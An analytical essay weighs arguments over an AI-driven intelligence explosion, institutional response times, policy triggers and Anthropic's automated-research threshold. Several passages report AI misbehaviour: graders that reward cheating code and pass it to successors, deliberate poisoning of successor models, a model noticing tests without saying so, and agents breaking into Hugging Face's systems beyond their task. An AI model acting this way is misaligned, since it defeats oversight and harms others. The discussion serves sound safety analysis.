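Thorstad also argues that the philosophical defences of the singularity don't meet the burden of proof. The best known is David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers saw that Good's argument also needs the premise that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the premise holds and people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 rounds, the latest machine would be about eleven times as intelligent as people, assuming such a ratio is meaningful.

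In support of the premise, Chalmers observed that small differences in ability among people can make huge differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person of his day invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is evidence about only one step, and a singularity requires many. He seems right, because Turing's example is compatible with gains that shrink every round and remain small in total.

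Thorstad makes a similar objection to Nick Bostrom, who expresses the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied to a system, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom gives reasons to think recalcitrance could be low around the time AI reaches human level. Thorstad answers that an explosion also requires it to stay low through a long series of improvements.

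Later authors have mostly tried to estimate the strength of the feedback instead of relying on a general premise, as Eth and Davidson did when they collected values of r. With these estimates, they can answer Thorstad better than Chalmers could in 2010, but not completely, because r may change beyond the range that anyone has measured. Such a change is less of a worry over a few years' worth of progress than over many orders of magnitude of intelligence, so Thorstad's objection is weaker against a brief explosion than against the singularity he describes.

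Chalmers anticipated a different worry, that intelligence might not be a single quantity. His argument requires only an ability that helps to increase itself and other abilities that tend to rise with it. The ability to do AI research is an obvious candidate for the self-increasing ability. Robin Hanson questions whether other abilities would rise with it, because he doubts that gains in coding and mathematics will carry over to other work. Chalmers also allowed that the sequence could stop because of a disaster, or because people or the machines themselves chose not to continue. Advocates of an agreement are in effect trying to get people to make that choice.

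### Is intelligence inside a single mind?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion more fundamentally. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems, so it can't be raised by improving the brain alone. A brain adapted to one environment would, in his view, be of little use in a very different one, and people owe most of their abilities to tools and knowledge that others built up over generations. On this view, if the world around a brilliant AI stayed the same, its surroundings would soon limit what it could do, much as many people with extremely high IQs accomplish nothing remarkable.

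Chollet added that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet it seems to advance at a steady pace even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. This is another form of the diminishing returns already included in r.

Yudkowsky replied the same year, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world is only one of those possibilities and a highly ordered one, so one mind can be better than another at practically everything that matters in it. Chimpanzees also provide some evidence against Chollet. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to do physics, so the brain must matter a great deal, as the environment does.

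How far Chollet's argument applies to AI research depends on the AI's environment. An AI system that improves software works with code, test results and experiments, and it can build more of that environment itself, as AI tools already do when they generate training environments. The argument applies better to work that requires factories, patients or other people's cooperation. The environment would then limit what an explosion could accomplish in the world more than it would limit progress in software.

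He later made his view of intelligence more precise. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and the experience it gets. He still held that even human intelligence is general only within the range of problems people face. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, which aims to build AI that learns this way and use it to speed up science. Expecting AI to speed up science a great deal is consistent with doubting a runaway process, and Field and colleagues continue to list him among the critics who hold that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns stand in the way.

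The sociologist James Evans, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google accept that an explosion may come, but expect it to come from large numbers of AI agents and people who specialise, argue and check one another, rather than from a single superior mind. Their paper *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in Science in March 2026, argues that earlier leaps in intelligence were also social, as when language and institutions let people think together. They think people should govern this society of agents and humans with rules and institutions that balance its members against each other, instead of focusing only on making each AI system obedient.

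This undermines Good's picture of one machine designing the next, but not necessarily the speed of the explosion. 80,000 Hours and most of the growth models also describe an explosion driven by a large society of AI workers. Such a society would run into Trammell's limits on coordination, and how fast it could grow would depend on whether its institutions improved along with its numbers. The social picture changes the prospects for control more than the case for urgency. Many agents might keep one another in check, but they could also produce unintended results too quickly for anyone to follow.

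### How researchers divide

AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about one version of the argument, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In the 2016 survey, 29% of those who answered thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered at least in part, a majority gave it about even odds or better.

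Advocates and critics can both use these numbers, depending on how they count the people who answered "about even". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, cites surveys of researchers as support for the possibility of rapidly accelerating growth, and the surveys can't support much more than that. The question also assumes that AI will do most research, so someone who thinks this won't happen for fifty years can still call the argument likely to be correct.

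Interviews by Field and colleagues help explain such answers. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profits. The team found them through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. They looked for people with contrary views, but researchers who accept such an invitation probably take the subject more seriously than those who don't. One person developed the categories, and Claude sorted some of the answers, so the counts are approximate.

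Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 expressed both the worry and the doubt. Their position resembles that of the person in the earlier example who thinks an explosion is improbable but still wants to prepare for it. The limit interviewees mentioned most often was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews, while data came up in five.

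The sharpest division was between companies and universities. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers said they had watched many confident objections turn out to be false. Academics said decades of broken promises had made their field sceptical, and some pointed out that companies need to impress investors. One participant said that a scientist who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split doesn't show which group is right, because in each group the evidence people see and the pressure they are under favour the same view.

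They also disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured some form of transparency.

The interviews and the 2023 survey predate the measurements at Anthropic. Field and colleagues asked what evidence would change people's minds, and the most common answer, given eight times, was better coding. One professor said he would be impressed by 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so some forecasters might have to revise their views. Another participant had asked for a tenfold boost to AI researchers' productivity. Cotra infers a boost of about that size, but Kwa infers one a quarter as large, so whether AI has met this standard remains in dispute.

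## Would institutions be overtaken?

Even if the bottlenecks are overcome and AI progress accelerates sharply, it doesn't follow that society couldn't handle the result (premise 3). People who accept that premise tend to worry about different things. Some fear that new ways of doing harm will arrive before the defences against them. Others fear that people will be unable to check research they no longer do, or that whoever is ahead will escape the rivals, courts and voters who now constrain them. These claims need separate tests, because evidence for one has little bearing on the others.

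### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the fullest account of what institutions would face, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine all the scientific, technological and political developments from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that those involved would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

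The danger comes from what doesn't speed up. If everything did, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest picturing the century at its normal length, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections, court calendars and treaty negotiations would be similarly slow relative to events.

Their argument that this could happen does not depend on a software feedback loop. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so together these trends could support about 25 times as many AI workers each year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a tiny share of the world's research. But if AI one day does as much research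 thinking as all human researchers together, and its contribution then grows only fivefold a year, total research effort would triple in the first year and then grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, assuming that training runs stop getting bigger and the other trends slow down. Over ten years, that still multiplies it by about ten million. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort, after allowing for diminishing returns. To be safe, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, because experiments and equipment won't multiply as fast as thinking does. The cautious case still exceeds this higher requirement by a factor of about a thousand.

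A tenfold allowance leaves less margin than it appears to, because it doesn't account for the possibility that a shortage of laboratories would cap progress, much as a shortage of chips could cap AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems doing research could design far better experiments, reuse old data and simulate much of what people now test physically. They also point out that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest one. That is a fair point about the average, but institutions have to deal with particular technologies. A century's worth of progress mostly in mathematics and software would strain them quite differently from a century's worth that included the atomic bomb.

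MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They think it fairly likely that AI will reach that point within a decade or two. The resulting "grand challenges" range from insect-sized armed drones to the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They claim that people would have to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, with little time for any of them, but not that fast progress would be worse than slow progress overall.

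MacAskill and Moorhouse think better AI would help institutions decide faster, and that some problems can wait until that help is available. But a group could use moderately capable AI to seize power before anyone has an AI adviser good enough to help prevent it. Officials may also be slow to use the help they have. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best publicly available models.

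### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this whole picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They don't mean "normal" to belittle AI. They expect its capabilities to keep improving, perhaps rapidly, but deny that society must change at the same speed.

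*AI as Normal Technology* argues that an invention has to pass through several stages before it affects many people, and that each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on the paper use programming as an example. Language models come first, then a product such as an AI code editor, then individuals who use it to make simple apps, and finally wider changes in how people use software. The last stage can take decades because organisations and laws have to change too. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the problems caused by the delay are well known.

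They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (how much it can change the world). A highly capable AI system with no bank account, machinery or authority has little power, and people decide how much to grant it. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the essay, control stays mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work consists of directing AI. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, considers this distinction central to the dispute, because those who fear superintelligence tend to treat more capable models as more powerful almost by definition.

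If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, premise 3 fails even if premises 1 and 2 hold. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they had barely mentioned self-improvement because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society can worry less about the speed of development. METR's finding at Anthropic would presumably not have changed their minds.

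*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes nearly all of this. It challenges six theses of *AI as Normal Technology*, beginning with slow adoption. dkalish adds that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will push organisations to adopt AI faster than they did earlier technologies. That may be right, but it would shorten the delay without removing it, and hospitals and courts don't usually yield to competitive pressure.

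The adopters who matter most for an intelligence explosion are the AI companies. A frontier developer that wants AI to do its research doesn't have to wait for customers, regulators or a reluctant workforce. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and warn that a great acceleration could happen inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside. So adoption could be slow in the rest of the economy and still very fast in the companies where AI would speed up AI research. Slow adoption elsewhere might even make matters worse by leaving the public and its representatives with an outdated idea of what AI can do.

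At most, this reply establishes that a company would have very capable AI internally. As Hanson's doubts suggest, skill at AI research may not carry over to other work. Toner and colleagues note that if AI needed large amounts of new data or slow trial and error in other fields, the explosion would affect the world only after a lag. Governments could use that lag to respond, though nobody has good evidence on how long it would last.

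### Where attack outruns defence

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal who wants to use a new model can start the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore base their confidence about deliberate misuse on a different argument, about whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

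In software security, attack and defence can both move at machine speed. Tools called fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks, have for years found far more flaws than any human could, and anyone can download them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fuzzers became mainly a defensive tool. Defenders have better access to their own systems, so they can search them more thoroughly and repair what they find. If AI speeds up finding flaws a hundredfold, it can also help speed up fixing them by as much. Chan and colleagues agree that attack and defence could keep pace with each other here, though they mention in a note that human procedures may still slow defenders down.

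Institutions that are slow to install repairs can become much more exposed to attack even when attackers and defenders have equally good AI. Suppose AI takes an hour to find a flaw and another hour to write the repair, but a hospital takes a month to install it because someone has to check that the scanners still work. If attackers used to need several weeks to exploit a newly published flaw, the hospital was exposed for a few days. If they now need only hours, it is exposed for nearly the whole month. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they recall that teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline in the early years of the internet.

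Pandemics are worse for the defender. AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, as Chan and colleagues observe, but the virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, transport and inject the vaccine. If a vaccine takes one month to design and nine to test, produce and distribute, AI that designs it instantly shortens the wait only from ten months to nine, and the epidemic grows just as fast in the meantime.

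Physical work also slows attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. The asymmetry is greatest after a release, because until then the attacker depends on slow physical steps that defenders can make harder.

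Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should invest mainly in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and rely much less on nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could break it altogether. Open models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. They also fear that nonproliferation would threaten liberty. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

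Hardly anyone in this debate opposes resilience, and Chan and colleagues also want better medical countermeasures and emergency plans. But resilience depends on the institutions whose speed is in question. Governments would have to pass laws, fund hospitals and coordinate many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the American federal government as bad at this. They sensibly want to repair it, but such repairs take years. If AI progress accelerated before the repairs were finished, their diagnosis would support premise 3.

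### Research that nobody can check

People could also lose track of how AI systems come to be the way they are, because one generation of AI helps determine what the next one learns. Developers already use language models at massive scale to judge other models' output. According to Toner and colleagues, this includes filtering training data, grading answers and parts of safety training.

A flaw can pass down this chain without anyone intending it. Suppose a model that grades programming exercises gives full marks to code that passes the tests by cheating. The next model, trained on those grades, learns to cheat. When it becomes the grader, it may be even more lenient, which would train its successor to cheat more. If reviewers catch nine out of ten new flaws in each generation and the rest persist, after ten generations as many flaws will have accumulated as one generation would introduce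 without review. That takes a decade at one generation a year, but about a year at one every five weeks. Chan and colleagues also consider a deliberate version, in which an AI system with goals of its own "poisons" the development of its successors.

People could in principle catch such things by reading the work. Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that ten thousand AI researchers, each producing about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would write around a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time can read about a hundred million words a day, or roughly one part in ten thousand of that output. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, that share would fall to about one part in a million four years later.

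Reviewers can check a random sample instead of reading everything. The trillion tokens amount to a billion passages of 1,000 tokens each. If reviewers sample 100,000 of these a day, a fault that affects one passage in a thousand would turn up about a hundred times a day, and they could hardly miss it. But if the fault is in a single passage, they have one chance in ten thousand of seeing it. The volume of text therefore makes rare faults much harder to find than common ones, and a deliberately planted flaw would be rare.

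The remedy is to have AI systems read the work and flag whatever looks suspicious. Lermen raises two difficulties. Studies of other kinds of automation have found that people who supervise a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it. The AI overseer also has to be trustworthy, which is what alignment research is trying to achieve. He expects AI to speed up that research less than capabilities research, because a program can score code or mathematics, while nobody knows how to score honesty reliably. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs in 29% of test transcripts that the model had registered that it was being tested. Its written output mentioned this in only about 1%, so an overseer that relied on that output would have missed nearly all of these cases.

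As evidence on the other side, Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already beaten human experts at one AI safety research problem, and that AI might accelerate safety work generally. But that problem had a measurable result, so the success is only weak evidence that AI can do the parts of alignment that Lermen considers hard to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI systems without aligning them, by imposing outside limits on what the systems can do, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A leading developer had failed to take adequate precautions while its staff were still in charge of the research, and its agents harmed another company without being deployed in the ordinary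 sense. Better engineering could fix those precautions, but it is hard to see why control would get easier once the agents did most of the work and their developer was in more of a hurry.

### How a lead of a few months grows

The remaining fear is that whoever is in front could pull much further ahead. Suppose two companies follow exactly the same path, six months apart. Chan and colleagues assume that software currently doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, which would make the leader's software about 2.5 times as efficient as the follower's. If both companies progressed ten times as fast, the same six-month gap would contain five years' worth of progress at the current rate, or about 13 doublings, and the leader's software would be about 10,000 times as efficient.

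| Lead | Software gap at today's pace | Progress made in that time at ten times the pace | Software gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 10 months' worth | 5 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 2.5 years' worth | 100 times |
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 5 years' worth | 10,000 times |

The gap between the leader and the follower takes time to open. In Chan and colleagues' model, the leader reaches the tenfold pace about 17 months after full automation, with software about 500 times as good as when it started. The follower is then where the leader was at month 11, with software about ten times as good as the leader's starting point, so the gap is fiftyfold. It reaches 10,000-fold only if the tenfold pace lasts another six months, and that pace would be hard to sustain if easy improvements are running out.

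The gap between the two companies widens because progress is accelerating. If software had always doubled every two weeks, the ratio between them would never change. MacAskill and Moorhouse state the general rule that when growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same trajectory. When the leader slows down near some limit, the follower closes most of the gap within six months, so even an enormous lead may be brief.

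Copying could keep the gap between the leader and a follower small. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But if progress ran ten times as fast, the follower would have to cut its delay from six months to about 18 days to hold the gap at 2.5-fold. It could do that by stealing the leader's model, but probably not by learning from the leader's published products, especially if companies kept their best systems to themselves for longer, as Toner and colleagues expect.

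Would software 10,000 times as good let its owner override every rival? Here the distinction between capability and power matters. On the same chips, the leader could run up to 10,000 times as many AI workers, or fewer and cleverer ones. It would not have a single extra ship or factory, and a rival with nuclear weapons could still retaliate. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a truly effective missile defence would remove that threat, but someone would have to build it, and rivals might notice. Cyberspace, which Chan and colleagues give as an example, is the most plausible place for a decisive lead, because digital attacks need little that the leader would have to manufacture. The journalist Derek Thompson goes further, suggesting that the first country across the threshold might gain a durable advantage in global power. That would require it to convert a temporary lead in software into something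 lasting, such as industry or territory, before the others caught up. (The mere possibility may change how rivals behave long before anyone achieves it.)

Courts and voters would face the same timing problem as lawmakers, since an ordinary lawsuit or a term of office could outlast several generations of the technology. Rulers have also always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, so even dictators have to keep enough of them loyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that armies and bureaucracies of obedient AI would remove this check. But governments would first have to hand those jobs over to AI, and they could do so over thirty years as easily as over three. Slower AI research would therefore delay this danger without preventing it, and laws about who may command such systems might do more.

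Inside an AI company, the check on executives disappears sooner. Researchers can now refuse to work on something they consider dangerous, or leave for a competitor, and the company can't easily do without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. Executives would then need the agreement of far fewer people, just when their decisions mattered most. This could happen without any election or court ruling.

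## When to act: before, at a warning sign, or during

Employees, courts and rival states can restrain an AI company more easily before progress accelerates than afterwards. Premise 4 is the broader claim that measures in general work much better before the acceleration than during it, though how much better depends on the measure. An official who already has the authority can stop a training run in an afternoon. But it can take years to pass the law that gives her that authority, or to develop verification methods that let one party check whether another is keeping an agreement.

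### Policy time and explosion time

In the model Chan and colleagues use, a fully automated laboratory reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. Governments rarely finish anything complicated in that time. Three cases illustrate the difference: the European Union's AI Act, the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up all nuclear tests except underground ones, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

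| Rule | Start | In effect | Time taken | Compared with 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021, Commission proposes the Act | August 2026, Commission can enforce these rules | 5 years 3 months | 3.7 times as long |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958, talks open in Geneva | October 1963 | 4 years 11 months | 3.5 times as long |
| Montreal Protocol | March 1985, states sign a framework convention | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months | 2.7 times as long |

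These cases probably make governments look faster than they are, since many laws and treaties never take effect. But the figures also depend on the starting date chosen. The last round of test-ban talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and the treaty was in force within three months. Negotiators could finish so quickly because they had already spent almost five years arguing about which explosions each side could detect from a distance. They also dropped the hardest part, a ban on underground tests, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

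The history of the AI Act is also a reason not to rush legislation. Seventeen months after the proposal, neither the European Parliament nor the member governments had settled their position. But the original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A faster legislature might have passed the law without them, and they are now the rules that matter most to frontier developers.

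The 17 months don't begin until AI does all the research, so governments also have whatever time is left before that. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If full automation came then, and the 17-month estimate were right, progress would reach the tenfold pace in spring 2030. A law proposed at the end of 2026 that took as long as the AI Act would take effect in early 2032, nearly two years later. If full automation took until 2035, the same law would already have been in effect for years. So premise 4 is a reason to start *this year* only if premise 1 comes true fairly soon. Chan and colleagues' evidence on dates is tentative. They cite extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting months by mid-2028, which is still short of doing all the research.

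Governments can also act much faster than the table suggests. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and Congress passed the law within two weeks. The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage assets, but the law was loose enough that it could soon switch to buying shares in the banks. But everyone could see that crisis, and the department that would spend the money already existed. An intelligence explosion might begin inside a company with few outward signs, and no government department has long experience of managing one. Emergency action is a realistic plan only if governments first set up a way to notice the emergency and make someone able to respond.

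### When acting early pays

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the choice of timing depends on. Suppose early action causes a loss of 1 whether or not an explosion comes, an unmanaged explosion causes a loss of 50, and early action cuts the loss from an explosion by a fifth, or 10. If p is the probability of an explosion, early action saves 10p on average, which is more than the loss of 1 when p is above 10%.

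The probability may be about that high. Clark's 60% is the chance of an AI that trains its successor, not of an explosion. Multiplying it by Forethought's roughly even odds that software progress accelerates after full automation gives about 30%. Someone who accepts both figures, and sees a one-in-three chance that institutions couldn't cope with the acceleration, would arrive at about 10%. The case for acting early is then a close call, and modest changes to the example can decide it.

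Bad design can raise the break-even probability. It rises to 20% if the rules cost 2 instead of 1 or cut the loss by a tenth instead of a fifth, and to 40% if both happen. If the rules make an explosion more harmful, for instance by driving research into secret projects, they aren't justified at any probability.

False alarms matter because governments may need the public to believe a later warning. Suppose that acting early when no explosion follows reduces the net benefit by a further 2 through lost credibility. The net benefit of early action is then 10p − 1 − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25%. This assumes that people would blame the advocates for warning of a disaster that never came. They might instead give the rules some credit for preventing it, but that would be hard to prove.

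Another option, besides acting early or doing nothing, is to wait for a warning and act then. Suppose a clear warning comes in time in 80% of cases with an explosion, and a false warning comes in 10% of cases without one. Acting on a warning costs 1, as before. The table gives the probability of an explosion above which acting now is the better choice.

| If action at the warning works | Acting now is better above |
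|---|---|
| As well as early action | 33% |
| Half as well | 13% |
| Hardly at all | 10% |

Someone who thinks an explosion has a 20% chance should wait if acting at the warning works just as well as acting now, because waiting has an expected benefit of about 1.4, compared with 1 for acting now. If acting at the warning works half as well, the same person should act now, because the expected benefit of waiting falls to about 0.6. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of an explosion and still disagree about whether to act now if they disagree about premise 4.

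The example treats p as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI risk as a fixed probability of disaster, because the people who build and govern AI can change the odds. Early action would be worth taking at a lower probability than the example implies if it also made an explosion less likely, but only at a higher one if early rules pushed research towards less careful developers.

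### The Collingridge dilemma

Choosing between acting early and waiting for better evidence is an old problem in technology policy. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't foresee which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could have planned for fewer cars at little cost, but hardly anyone knew it would need to.

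An intelligence explosion would make the dilemma worse by shortening the period when people know enough to act and can still do so easily. With cars, that period lasted decades. With AI research, convincing evidence that acceleration is sustaining itself might arrive only months before the research moves too fast for lawmakers to keep up. A slower acceleration would leave several years, so waiting would be less risky and would probably lead to better rules.

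Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since people deciding in ignorance will often be wrong. This favours measures that a government can tighten or drop as evidence comes in, rather than permanent agencies with permanent powers. It also favours gathering information early, because governments won't learn things such as how far automation has gone just by waiting for companies to tell them.

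Preparing to limit AI development is also different from limiting it. In June 2026 Anthropic asked the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic also warned in *When AI builds itself* that self-improvement could come before most institutions are ready. Creating such an option takes effort, but it doesn't have to be used. In the worked example, good preparation by a government makes action at the warning more effective, which strengthens the case for waiting to impose limits. Someone who accepts premise 4 can therefore favor urgent preparation without favoring an immediate slowdown.

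### What a good trigger needs

A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that puts planned limits on AI into effect. It is a middle course between limiting AI now and waiting to see what happens. The limits apply only if the condition is met, and governments and companies then don't have to start by debating what to do.

The hardest part is deciding what to measure. Suppose a company lets AI agents choose which experiments to run. Research gets faster, the company trains a better model, its test scores rise, and perhaps months later the company releases it. Early indicators, such as the share of experiments that AI chooses, give more warning but are weaker evidence that capabilities will grow faster. Public test scores and other late indicators measure capabilities themselves but come too late. Chan and colleagues recommend watching both the share of research contributions that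 AI makes and the pace of progress, including gains in algorithmic efficiency. To judge whether an explosion is likely, they also want to know how companies divide research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. They find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

The level of the trigger determines how much warning it gives. In Chan and colleagues' model, the pace of progress doubles about nine and a half months after full automation and reaches the tenfold level about seven and a half months after that. If the data take three months to collect and a panel takes two to decide, a trigger set at a doubled pace leaves less than three months before the tenfold level. A trigger at 1.5 times today's pace would go off about three months earlier but produce more false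 alarms. A trigger at three times today's pace would leave no time after the panel's decision.

That schedule doesn't apply directly to the present, because the feedback is weaker while people still direct the research. Even if Anthropic has doubled its pace, a tenfold pace could be much more than seven and a half months away, or never come. A trigger based only on speed can't distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration from a one-time gain. A better trigger would also include an estimate of how much additional research each improvement in AI brings, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate.

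Measurement error also makes it hard to tell whether a trigger has been reached. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up in test scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. If a treaty had set its trigger at 2, the parties could have used the same interval to argue either that the trigger had been reached or that it hadn't. Agreeing beforehand on how to treat uncertainty would avoid this. For instance, the treaty could count the trigger as reached once there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure is above 2.

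Who does the measuring also matters. The company has the data but may lose money if the trigger goes off, and it can influence the result without lying. For example, if a limit applies once AI leads half of the research tasks, the company can split a few human-led tasks into smaller ones and stay below half. Outsiders have less reason to do this, but they see only what the company shows them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring assessment by independent third parties, either accredited private auditors or public bodies. This would be better than letting the company choose which outsiders to invite, as long as the assessors may publish their conclusion even when the evidence has to stay secret.

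### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

Anthropic has come closest to trying such a trigger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for automated research. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear, and said the update didn't significantly change the substance.

Zinner describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that Anthropic makes two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

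Much of this is well designed. Anthropic counts progress in capabilities and says this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, so a survey of enthusiastic staff can't establish a doubling. It also excludes doublings that come mainly from more staff or chips. An expected doubling is enough, so the company doesn't have to wait for test scores to confirm it.

The baseline is harder to define because Anthropic compares its pace both with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI and with what it would expect today without such help. METR's 1.9-fold figure is relative to the pace before October 2025. If METR's guess about AI's share is right, Anthropic would now manage about 1.2 times that earlier pace without AI, so the speed-up over today's baseline is only about 1.6-fold. The same data can therefore seem close to the threshold or well short of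 it. Applying the threshold also takes a lot of judgment about what counts as "plausible", "substantial" and "likely".

Anthropic published its risk report for February to July on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests to measure. The company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports. It based this judgment partly on leading indicators. METR had asked for this kind of evidence after reviewing Anthropic's February report, and had also objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration *before* full automation.

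In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the AI R&D speed-up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later estimate was 1.7 times. The company had still not declared that it had met the threshold.

In its review of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra went further than her METR colleagues and concluded from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

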